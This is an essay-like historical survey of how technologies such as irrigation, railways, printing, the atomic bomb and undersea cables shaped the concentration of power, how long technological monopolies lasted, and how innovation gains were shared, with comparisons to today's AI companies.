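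Their explanation is that a few people could monopolise water by guarding the part of a canal system nearest the source. In Persia in the 1920s, a wealthy family could buy desert land, pay for the waterworks and attract hundreds of tenants, who had nowhere else to get water and fell into something close to slavery. Egyptian officials could also predict the harvest from the height of the Nile flood and set taxes in advance, so they had less need to bargain with farmers. By contrast, as *Where Does Democracy Thrive* points out, "nobody can own the rain", and a single family can run a rain-fed grain farm.

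No government chooses its climate, so the method deals with reverse causation, but it can't rule out that dry countries are less democratic for some other reason. The 2012 version found that the relationship persisted after adjusting for continent, oil production and income, though it was weaker among former colonies. Farmers can dig and share canals without a lord, and Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) documents many who did. Bentzen and colleagues think that irrigation gave landowners in the past enough wealth and power to resist democracy when it spread elsewhere, but they don't claim that canals make a modern country autocratic.

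### Railways, mass armies and the vote

Railways were expensive and needed heavy industry, so by Orwell's reasoning they should have strengthened the few. They did help governments move troops against rebels, but they also made governments need far more soldiers.

Before the railway, an army had to find much of its food along its route, which limited how many soldiers could march together. Trains could carry recruits to the front and keep them supplied. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and found that railways greatly increased the size of armies. They found little evidence that the French Revolution, with its mass conscription, was the turning point. In the late twentieth century, missiles and aircraft that could strike accurately from a distance made huge armies less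 useful, and armies shrank.

Reverse causation is a bigger concern in this study than in the work on crops. Following the same countries for centuries helps separate the effect of railways from lasting differences between countries, such as location. But a government that wanted a large army might also build railways to move it, and Prussian generals took a close interest in where the lines went.

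Scholars disagree about whether mass armies then widened the vote. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in *Military Organization and Society* (1954) that societies become more equal when a larger share of people serve in the military, because rulers have to keep them willing to fight. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote", and Sweden gave nearly all men the vote in 1909, eight years after introducing general conscription. During the First World War, Britain's Parliament had to reconsider who could vote, because existing residence rules would have disqualified many soldiers serving abroad. In 1918 it gave the vote to all adult men and to most women over 30.

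However, Britain had already widened its electorate in 1832, 1867 and 1884, when its army was made up of volunteers. Prussia conscripted men from 1814, but until 1918 its state elections gave more weight to the votes of people who paid more tax. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until the 1960s.

Conscripts seem to have gained most when they had some way to bargain. During the First World War, Blaise Diagne represented four coastal towns of Senegal in the French parliament. He helped recruit soldiers and in 1916 secured full French citizenship for the towns' inhabitants. France conscripted many other West Africans who had no such representative, and they remained subjects without a vote.

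### Guns and steamships in colonial conquest

In 1800 Europeans and their descendants controlled about 35 per cent of the world's land, and by 1914 about 84 per cent. Daniel Headrick, who gives these figures in *The Tools of Empire* (1981), argues that new technology made conquest cheap enough to be worth attempting. Steamships took European forces up rivers, quinine protected them from malaria, and breech-loading rifles let them fire several times faster than opponents with muskets.

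Steamships helped Britain win its first war with China, from 1839 to 1842. China's coastal defences were weak, but its capital lay far inland. British steamers, including the iron-hulled *Nemesis*, helped bring a fleet up the Yangtze to where the Grand Canal crosses it. The canal carried much of Beijing's grain, which the government collected as tax. Within weeks of losing control of the crossing, the Chinese government signed a peace treaty on British terms.

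The *Nemesis* belonged to the East India Company, a trading company that also ruled much of India. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, compares the company's power with that of today's technology giants. It points out that the giants, unlike the company, have no armies, although their cultural and political influence may be greater.

Rifles fit Orwell's rule only in part. They were cheap to buy and simple to use, but their steel barrels and brass cartridges were hard to make without modern industry. African smiths could repair muskets, and some copied breech-loading rifles by hand, but they couldn't match a European factory. In 1890 the colonial powers agreed at Brussels to restrict sales of modern firearms across most of Africa. In 1898, at Omdurman in Sudan, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns, artillery and modern rifles killed about 11,000 people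 and lost fewer than 50. Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia had managed to import large numbers of rifles, and in 1896 his army defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa. Ethiopia also had other advantages, including a larger army and a commander who could unite the country's regional lords.

European rulers also depended on people who could refuse orders. Most of the East India Company's soldiers were Indian. In 1857 many of those in Bengal mutinied, partly because of a rumour that the grease on cartridges for a new rifle contained cow and pig fat. The British nearly lost control of northern India. Afterwards Britain raised the proportion of British troops and kept most artillery out of Indian hands. It still needed Indian soldiers, but these changes made another mutiny less likely to succeed.

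### The printing press

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450. Rulers soon saw that printing could be useful for their own laws and propaganda, but dangerous in other hands. In 1535 Francis I of France banned printing altogether after Protestants put up posters attacking the Catholic Mass, but he soon abandoned the ban. In 1557 the English Crown tried a more practical approach and gave a London guild, the Stationers' Company, control of nearly all printing in the country. The Crown wanted help finding forbidden books, and the guild's members wanted to keep out competitors.

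England's censorship system worked moderately well until the 1640s, when the king and Parliament went to war and it broke down. London printers then produced thousands of political pamphlets. Parliament later restored licensing but let it lapse for good in 1695.

Control was even harder in the German-speaking lands, where hundreds of princes and cities made their own rules. The emperor banned Martin Luther's writings in 1521, but a printer who couldn't sell them in one city could often sell them in the next. Jared Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2014) estimated that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. Presses may have gone to cities already more open to new ideas. To address this, Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz to predict whether it had a press, because early printers had learned the trade there and tended to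 settle nearby. But distance from Mainz could also have affected a city's religion in other ways, such as through trade along the Rhine.

Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold (2015), in *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, found that cities with more competition among printers produced more Protestant books and were more likely to write the Reformation into law. They used the deaths of printers, which opened the market to new firms, to separate the effect of competition from that of a city's existing religious sympathies.

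Wide access to printing weakened the Catholic Church but did not put ordinary people in power. Princes and city councils often gained most, because they took over church property and the right to appoint clergy.

The Ottoman Empire is a partial exception to the failure to control printing. Jewish printers worked in Istanbul from the 1490s, but the first officially approved press for Turkish books opened there only in the 1720s. Many historians have attributed the delay to a ban by the sultans. Kathryn Schwartz argues in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) that the evidence for such a ban is weak, and readers content with handwritten books may have had little interest in printed ones.

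### Railway owners and legislators

In the United States, railways gave a few private owners influence over government. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. A farming town with only one line had to accept the railway company's terms or use a much slower way to reach a market.

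Railway companies had strong reasons to court politicians, because they depended on government for land, loans and permission to build. The owners of the Union Pacific had the railway hire their own construction company, Crédit Mobilier, at inflated prices, which it paid partly with government-backed loans. In 1867 and 1868 one of the owners, the congressman Oakes Ames, sold shares in the construction company to other members of Congress for well below their value. He wrote that he wanted to place them where they would do the most good. After newspapers exposed the scheme in 1872, Congress censured Ames and one other member. Smaller favours were routine, and many legislators and judges travelled on free passes.

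This influence outlasted the first attempts to end it. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, but Kshirsagar notes that its limits on the railways took almost two more decades to become effective. In 1894, railway workers across much of the country stopped work in support of strikers at the Pullman carriage factory. The attorney general, Richard Olney, who had been a railway lawyer and still received a retainer from a railway company, obtained a court order against the workers, and President Cleveland sent in troops.

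Even so, the owners never ruled the country. Richard White shows in *Railroaded* (2011) that they spent much of their effort lobbying against one another. They had no army of their own and needed the government's to break a national strike. Farmers could also vote, and several Midwestern states regulated railway rates in the 1870s. In 1910 California elected Hiram Johnson governor after he promised to get the Southern Pacific Railroad out of politics. Kshirsagar thinks that, unlike the railways, the largest AI and cloud companies can see in detail what their customers do with the technology and use that information to compete with them.

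### What rulers can't do alone

In all these cases, power depended on who could withhold something a ruler needed, whether soldiers, taxes or labour. David Hume made a similar point in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), writing that a sultan might drive unarmed subjects like animals but had to persuade his own guards.

The same dependence can defeat a seizure of power. In March 1920 rebel troops took Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor of Germany. Senior officials refused to carry out his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. The attempt collapsed in four days.

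Some quantitative evidence supports the role of taxes. Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026), in *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, scored 40 cases from 31 past societies by how far power was concentrated and ordinary people excluded. They used written records and physical remains, such as evidence of whether rulers made decisions in a palace or a council hall. Societies were more autocratic when their rulers drew on income from outside the local population, such as mines, trade routes, war booty or royal estates worked by slaves. This kind of funding statistically accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in autocracy, compared with 11 per cent for population size. Oil revenue may play a similar role today.

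The same study helps reconcile the findings on cereals and irrigation. The number of levels in a society's hierarchy was only weakly related to how autocratic it was. Grain may have let a state tax thousands of farmers, but a ruler who lived on those taxes had to take some account of the people who paid them. However, Feinman and colleagues show only a correlation, and a ruler who was already powerful might have found it easier to seize the mines.

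People can also refuse a ruler by leaving. The blog post *The Origins of States* summarises research by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, who found that states typically arose sooner in rich environments that were hard to leave. They reject crop type as the explanation, so they disagree with Mayshar and colleagues. But in both accounts, a state forms more easily where people can't keep themselves or their food out of its reach.

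Orwell's rule fails when an expensive weapon needs many willing people. Athens' main warship, the trireme, was expensive to build and maintain, but it needed 170 rowers, most of them poor. An Athenian critic of democracy conceded in the fifth century BC that it was fair for the poor to have more say than the rich, because they rowed the ships. Orwell counted battleships among the tyrannical weapons, but in October 1918 sailors on German battleships refused to put to sea for a last attack on the British, and the revolt that followed brought down the Kaiser within two weeks. It would be better to judge a weapon by how many people a ruler needs to build, pay for and operate it, and how easily they can refuse together. By that standard, a bomb that a few crews can deliver is more dangerous than a fleet that costs as much, and soldiers or officials made of software would be more dangerous still.

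Technology can also change how much employers gain from keeping workers powerless. *Landowners and Democracy* cites evidence from Prussia, where landowners who were short of workers were more likely to support the secret ballot. They had more to lose by intimidating voters, presumably because workers who were hard to replace could go elsewhere. *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?* (2020) argues that landowners oppose democracy less when they have less need to control labour, and it considers farm machinery as a cause. Farm machinery may therefore reduce landowners' opposition to democracy, but it also weakens farm workers' bargaining power because landowners need fewer of them to bring in the harvest.

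## How long have technological monopolies lasted?

The United States alone had the atomic bomb for four years and six weeks, from its first test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. If a weapon that needs only a few crews gives its owner power over everyone else, the effect should have been clearest then. The United States dropped two bombs on Japan in the first month, but it never made the Soviet Union submit, and it is doubtful whether the monopoly won even small concessions.

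### A small arsenal

The American stockpile was tiny for most of this period. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures of 6, 11, 32, 110 and 235 for the same years. The official figures are probably better, but in both series most of the growth came in 1948 and 1949.

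Hardly anyone knew these numbers at the time. Senator Brien McMahon was the main author of the law that put the weapons under civilian control. In a 1949 speech that appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), he asked whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs".

The bombs were also slow to prepare. According to David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), none of the 50 weapons in the stockpile in mid-1948 was assembled, and assembling one took 39 men more than two days. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to force a surrender by itself. The lead lasted four years, but for most of it the United States didn't have enough usable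 bombs to win a war with them.

### What Washington hoped to gain

James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make Soviet diplomats more flexible about Eastern Europe. But when the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945, the talks broke down over who should govern Romania and Bulgaria. Historians disagree about how the Soviet Union responded in the weeks before the meeting. Gar Alperovitz argues that American diplomacy became firmer after Hiroshima and that the Soviet Union briefly gave way, according to Gill's *Cold War Origins*. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that Stalin's policy hardened instead, according to the Times Higher Education review of their book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. On either account, any concessions had stopped by the end of September.

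The American monopoly on the atomic bomb didn't stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in June 1948. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, the same type that had bombed Hiroshima, although these aircraft couldn't carry atomic weapons. The Western powers supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Fear of the bomb may have discouraged him from shooting down the transport planes.

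Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had an atomic bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, otherwise close to pacifism, called for the United States to threaten war. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) gives several reasons why the United States didn't attack. The American public was tired of war and wanted its soldiers home. Planners had few bombs and didn't know where the Soviet atomic facilities were. They also expected the Soviet army to respond by overrunning much of Europe.

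Overconfidence probably also restrained the United States. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would most likely last until 1956, and many officials were so sure of their lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. If the government had known that the monopoly would last only four years, it might have behaved more aggressively.

The atomic monopoly most clearly helped the United States by letting it bring most of its army home and still threaten terrible damage if the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because the American military generally thought Stalin wanted to avoid a war.

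### The Baruch Plan

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly on certain conditions. In March 1946 a group of experts that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a bomb, while countries could still operate power stations. The experts thought inspection alone would fail, because a country with its own uranium plants could always divert some of the material. The United States would hand over its facilities in stages and its bombs last.

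Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier, who presented a revised plan on 14 June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and said that no member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. He also changed the plan to leave most mining to private companies and to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which every country would first ban atomic weapons and destroy those it had, and only then discuss how to check compliance.

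Each proposal required the other side to take the first risk. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch's survey would have removed both while the United States kept its bombs and could still abandon the plan. Gromyko's version would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing.

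Baruch and Gromyko spent much of the debate on the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe consider it irrelevant, because the real sanction for breaking the agreement would have been war, which no veto could prevent. They think inspection was the deeper obstacle. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to bomb, so Stalin had good reason to refuse them.

At the end of December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing, because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat had already told one of Baruch's aides in private that his government wanted to pursue its own policy without outside control. Cables from Stalin's archive,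 described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. But he had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and he seems to have wanted mainly to deny the Americans a political victory.

Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think it could have succeeded only in very different circumstances, such as a Soviet leadership willing to accept junior status or two powers of roughly equal strength. They also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome.

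The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, did better than the Baruch Plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a comparison by Boudreaux and colleagues, who note that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an unfair attempt to preserve American dominance. By 1968 the Soviet Union had a large nuclear arsenal of its own and shared the United States' interest in preventing other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

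### How the Soviet Union caught up

The United States tried to protect its lead by buying up uranium as well as by keeping secrets. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that a trust under General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, controlled 97 per cent of the world's known supply. This slowed the Soviet project. But hardly anyone had looked for uranium before the war, and it turned out to be fairly common. Soviet prospectors found it in Central Asia, and Soviet troops seized more in Germany.

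Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on details of the American project, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. The American government also gave away useful information when it published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical history of the project, days after Hiroshima. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. Groves had supported publication because he thought the report would help define what people could safely discuss.

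Even with good information, the Soviet Union faced an enormous industrial task. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles, including ruined factories and a shortage of uranium, but did not account for what Stalin would do to overcome them. Stalin took industrial equipment from Eastern Europe and put the bomb ahead of the needs of a very poor population.

Nearly all American forecasts overestimated how long the atomic monopoly would last. Groves's estimates in late 1945 ranged from 5 to 20 years. Physicists who had met their Soviet colleagues before the war tended to say about five. Many people kept saying "five years" as time passed, so the expected date kept moving later. In September 1948, less than a year before the first Soviet test, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. Groves knew more secrets than almost anyone, but he made some of the worst forecasts, partly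 because he knew how tightly he had controlled uranium.

The American advantage in numbers kept growing after the monopoly ended. The stockpile reached 18,638 weapons in 1960 and peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) and its earlier release. But additional bombs added less and less strategic value once the Soviet Union could be sure of retaliating. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such obvious plateau in the strategic value of AI, so a four-year lead in AI might matter more than the four-year nuclear monopoly did.

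### Silk, glass and spinning machines

Chinese silk is the standard example of a successful monopoly. People in China were making silk from domesticated silkworms by the third millennium BC. Europeans didn't learn how until about AD 552, when, according to the Byzantine historian Procopius, monks brought silkworm eggs to the emperor Justinian. Europe was therefore roughly 3,000 years behind, but China's nearer neighbours learned much earlier. Korea and Japan had silkworms by the third century AD, and the Central Asian kingdom of Khotan probably had them by the fifth.

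Chinese rulers may not have caused much of this delay. The best-known evidence for an export ban is a legend from Khotan, in which a princess smuggles silkworm eggs past the border guards in her headdress. Distance probably caused more of it, because anyone in Rome who wanted to make silk needed live eggs, mulberry leaves and someone who knew how to raise the worms, all from thousands of kilometres away.

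Venice's control of fine glass depended more on skilled people. In 1291 the city moved its glass furnaces to the island of Murano, mainly to prevent fires, but the move also made the workers easier to watch. Around 1450 Murano's glassmakers developed *cristallo*, an unusually clear glass. Venice punished glassmakers who took their skills abroad, but many left anyway. Antwerp had a workshop making Venetian-style glass by 1549 and London had one in the 1570s, so the monopoly on clear glass lasted about a century.

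Venice kept its dominance in large mirrors for longer. In 1612 the Florentine priest Antonio Neri published a book of glass recipes, but half a century later the French government still had to recruit mirror-makers from Murano. The recruits refused to train French workers, and most went home in 1667. By then a glassmaker in Normandy had worked out how to make good mirrors. France banned Venetian imports in 1672 and used its own mirrors for the Hall of Mirrors at Versailles, finished in 1684.

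Britain tried to protect its textile industry by law. It banned the recruitment of skilled workers for foreign countries in 1719 and the export of tools and machines for making cotton in 1774. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning frame in 1769, and by 1784 Johann Gottfried Brügelmann was running a copy of Arkwright's mill near Düsseldorf. Britain's lead in this technology had lasted about 15 years.

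The United States followed in 1790. Merchants in Rhode Island already had copies of Arkwright's machines but couldn't get them to work properly. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English mill, sailed to New York in 1789 without telling anyone his trade and built the merchants working machines from memory.

Britain lifted its restrictions on the emigration of skilled workers in 1824 and on the export of machinery in 1843. By then its machine-makers wanted foreign customers, while many cotton manufacturers still wanted to keep machines from foreign rivals. The laws may have delayed some competitors, but Britain's advantage didn't depend on them. Around 1850 it still had more than half of the world's cotton spindles, decades after other countries had learned to build them.

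### Britain's cable network

Britain dominated undersea telegraph cables from 1866, when the first lasting transatlantic cable opened, until the late 1920s, though it never had a complete monopoly. It owned about two-thirds of the world's cables in 1892 and still about half in 1923 (Daniel Headrick, *The Invisible Weapon*, 1991). British firms made most of the cable and owned most of the ships that could lay and repair it. The cables were insulated with gutta-percha, a tree gum from South East Asia that was traded largely through British Singapore.

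The network also gave Britain power over other countries' messages. During the Boer War, which began in 1899, Britain censored telegrams to southern Africa, and France and Germany responded by paying for more cables of their own. But hours after Britain declared war in August 1914, the British ship *Alert* cut Germany's cables in the English Channel. Britain was much harder to isolate. A British defence committee had calculated in 1911 that an enemy would need to cut 49 cables to do it.

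Germany then had to rely on radio and on other countries' cables, and Britain could intercept messages on both. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. His telegram travelled on an American diplomatic line that passed through Britain, where codebreakers read it. Its publication in March helped bring the United States into the war.

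Reddy argues in a short essay that this kind of leverage lasts only while the alternatives are expensive or inferior. In the 1920s, long-distance short-wave radio became a cheap alternative to the cables and took so much of their business that the main British cable companies merged with Marconi's radio company in 1929.

| Holder | What it controlled | Duration | How it ended | What the holder gained |
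|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Silk from domesticated silkworms | About 3,000 years over Europe, much less over its neighbours | Eggs and skills reached other countries | Valuable exports and diplomatic gifts |
| Venice | Clear glass and large mirrors | About 100 years for clear glass (c. 1450–1549); mirrors until the 1660s | Workers emigrated and rivals learned the craft | High prices for luxury exports |
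| Britain | Water-powered cotton spinning | About 15 years (1769–1784), although the export ban ran from 1774 to 1843 | Skilled workers and smuggled designs | An early start; probably little from the ban itself |
| Britain | Most undersea telegraph cables | About 60 years (1866 to the late 1920s) | Rival cables, then short-wave radio | Revenue, intelligence and the power to cut off an enemy |
| United States | The atomic bomb | Four years and six weeks (1945–1949) | Soviet effort, helped by espionage | Victory over Japan and a cheaper defence of Europe |

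### The second holder and the average country

In the twentieth century, great powers' technological leads over one another were usually short. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists when countries first acquired six strategically important technologies, including atomic bombs, satellites and long-range missiles. In each case, the second country followed within about five years. The Soviet Union beat the United States by four months in launching a satellite and by 23 days in putting a person into space.

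The length of a lead can also depend on what counts as catching up. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. Bostrom dates the Soviet one to 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a weapon that drew part of its energy from fusion, which makes the American lead about nine months. Zaidi and Dafoe use November 1955, when the Soviet Union tested a design comparable with the American one, for a lead of three years.

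Sometimes a third country acquired a technology long after the first two. China became the third country to launch a person into space in 2003, 42 years after the Soviet Union and the United States. The gap was shorter for the atomic bomb, which Britain tested in 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. The United States did not keep the bomb to itself for long, but even now only nine countries have it.

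Technologies have taken far longer to reach the average country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Records of a technology's first use in a country are often missing, so they estimated the date from how its use grew later. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The average lag was more than a century for steam and motor ships, but less than ten years for the internet.

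These lags often reflect a lack of money or engineers rather than anyone's control, as with households that can't afford an electricity connection. But slow adoption can keep a technology's benefits concentrated for decades after its inventor has lost control of it. Faster adoption doesn't fully solve this problem. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), that poor countries were getting new technologies sooner but falling further behind in how much they used them.

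### What protects a lead

Secrecy works best when very few people need to know the secret. The Chamberlens, a London family of surgeons and midwives, hid the design of their obstetric forceps for more than a century from the early 1600s, although anyone who saw the instrument could have copied it. The atomic bomb project employed more than 100,000 people, so some leaks were almost certain. The bombing of Hiroshima also revealed the most valuable fact, that a bomb would work.

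Tacit skill, the kind that people learn by practice and can't fully write down, is harder to steal than a document. Neri's recipes did not make France a producer of large mirrors, and the Rhode Island merchants needed Slater as well as the machines. But skilled people can move, which weakens this protection. It preserved Venice's monopoly on clear glass for about a century and Britain's on the spinning frame for only about 15 years.

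A scarce input can protect a lead until someone finds another source or a substitute. Silkworms protected one very well while no one could carry them across Asia alive. Uranium gave little protection because it only seemed rare. Today's specialised chip-making equipment is a different kind of scarce input because making it also takes great skill.

High cost excludes most countries but almost no great powers. It is a large part of why only three states have launched people into space. But it didn't stop Stalin from building an atomic bomb, because he could make his population bear the expense. Few states have nuclear weapons, partly because treaties and alliances discourage others from building them. A state that builds a bomb may face sanctions, and many that could afford one rely on American protection instead.

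Network position differs from these other protections because a rival gains little by copying one part of the network. Germany knew how to make and lay cables, but a few German cables could not replace a worldwide system with British landing stations at most of the important junctions. Britain's advantage lasted about 60 years, the longest of the industrial cases. China's silk monopoly lasted far longer because silkworms were scarce outside China and potential rivals were far away, a distance no modern technology could count on.

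### Monopolies that left no record

All these durations come from monopolies that became famous, often because they lasted. Suppose that 100 new technologies each start with one holder. Rivals copy 80 of them after one year, and the other 20 stay exclusive for 30 years. The average monopoly lasts 6.8 years, but a historian who finds only the 20 long ones will report an average of 30 years.

Bostrom's list partly avoids this problem because he chose technologies rather than monopolies, so the list includes leads of a few weeks. But great powers were racing to build the technologies he chose, and a lead may last longer when nobody else is trying to build the same thing.

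The record can also miss monopolies that their holders kept secret. Between 1970 and 1974, mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ worked out public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. Academics in the United States published the same idea in 1976, without knowing of GCHQ's work. GCHQ had lost its lead after a few years, but the public didn't learn about that lead until 1997.

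## Who receives the gains from a new technology?

Venice's glassmakers and Britain's cable companies earned high profits until rivals learned their craft or found a substitute. Once rivals arrive, sellers have to compete on price, and much of a technology's value passes to buyers. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Consumers received most of the rest through lower prices.

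### How little innovators keep

Nobody can observe the value of every invention, so Nordhaus compared productivity with profits across American business outside farming. When productivity rises, firms need less labour and capital for the same output. If innovators had kept most of those savings, profits would have risen well above the normal return on capital, but they rose only slightly. He estimated that an innovator at first keeps about 7 per cent of a cost saving, and that this share shrinks by about 20 per cent a year as others catch up.

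For a saving that lasts indefinitely, the innovator's share of the total value is

a × r / (r + d),

where *a* is the initial share, *d* is the yearly rate at which it shrinks and *r* is the discount rate, the rate at which people value later gains less than earlier ones. With *a* at 7 per cent, *d* at 20 per cent and *r* at about 9 per cent, the result is 2.2 per cent. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and still found that innovators captured only a tiny fraction.

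Suppose several firms make bicycle tyres for 10 dollars each and sell them at that price. One firm finds a way to make a tyre for 6 dollars. It charges 9.50 and takes the whole market of a million tyres a year, so it keeps 3.50 of each 4-dollar saving and the buyer gets 50 cents. After three years its rivals copy the method, and competition pushes the price down to 6 dollars. Over 20 years the method saves 80 million dollars, of which the first firm keeps 10.5 million, or 13 per cent. If nobody had copied the method, the firm could have kept 70 million.

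Nordhaus's estimate of the share innovators keep is an average over all productivity growth, including improvements from public research that no firm could have owned. A company with a strong patent or a dominant network may keep far more, and his data end before the rise of the largest internet companies. But productivity statistics miss much of the value of entirely new products, so the true share could be even lower. The estimate also doesn't measure which buyers gained or what happened to people who lost their jobs to the innovation.

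### Two generations of slow wages

Workers can wait a long time for their share of the gains, even when no single firm controls the technology. Richard Arkwright had lost his last patent on cotton machinery by 1785, and many British mill owners then used his methods. But in *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. Real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830.

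Wages then grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 per cent from 1840 to 1900 while output per worker rose by 90 per cent. Over the whole 120 years, output per worker grew by about 177 per cent and wages by about 150 per cent, so workers eventually received most of their share of the gains. But many who worked in the early decades died before wages caught up.

The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for work. In Allen's figures, it fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about 50 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth, then returned to 60 per cent by around 1900. The share going to profits rose from 20 to over 40 per cent, partly at the expense of landowners.

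Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. The new technology greatly increased the demand for machines and buildings, so their owners earned high returns. The rate of profit rose from about 10 per cent to more than 20. Most saving came from property owners, who invested these profits in more capital. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to meet the demand, and wages began to rise with productivity.

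Other historians blame the pause on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Gregory Clark thinks the pause never happened, because in his estimates workers' incomes grew faster than output per person. Allen is not convinced by Clark's wage or output figures.

*Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2022) used newer data and also found that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output, but it found little change in workers' share of income. Both can be true if the goods workers made became cheaper relative to the goods they bought. A weaver's pay might buy much more cloth than before but hardly any more bread. The long delay before living standards rose is therefore fairly well supported, but it is less certain that factory owners took a larger share of income.

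Averages also hide what happened to the people whom machines replaced directly. Kishtainy describes hand-loom weavers in Manchester who survived on collapsing wages by working 18 hours a day. He attributes the later rise in wages partly to the growth of new kinds of work, such as engineering and operating telephones, in the second half of the century.

### Countries that adopted a technology but used it less

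Countries have also gained unequally from technologies they all had. Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that poor countries have been adopting new technologies sooner but falling further behind rich ones in how much they use them. For example, two countries might both have tractors within ten years of their invention, but use them on nearly every farm in one country and on one farm in ten in the other.

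Late adoption explains a significant part of the divergence in incomes between countries during the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains the divergence during the twentieth. In a 2013 version of their paper, covering 25 technologies and 132 countries, Comin and Mestieri calculated that the two patterns together account for 80 per cent of the divergence since 1820. The calculation relies on a model of growth, and low incomes may also limit the use of technology, since poor people can't afford as many tractors.

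### Henry Ford and the leaders of AI

A few people can become extremely rich even when buyers receive most of the gains, because a small share of an enormous gain is still a fortune. Henry Ford's Model T was far cheaper than earlier cars, and by 1917 it made up more than 40 per cent of the cars on American roads. Millions of buyers benefited, and Ford's assets reached well over 1 per cent of American GDP.

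*Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* (The Economist, 2026) ranks American business leaders and puts Ford first. The newspaper examined 11 technological waves over 150 years, from railways to the internet, and picked the five most important people in each. It compared their personal wealth, how much control they had over their companies, and the companies' peak revenue, workforce and market value. It scaled these figures to the economy or population of the time.

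John D. Rockefeller was richer than Ford, with a fortune of about 1.5 per cent of GDP, but employed far fewer people. In 1925 Ford's company, which his family owned outright, employed about 0.15 per cent of the American population. Elon Musk ranked eighth and Mark Zuckerberg eleventh, mostly because of cars, rockets and social media. The leaders whose power depends more directly on AI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google, all ranked in the bottom half. They had small workforces and much less control over their companies than Ford had over his.

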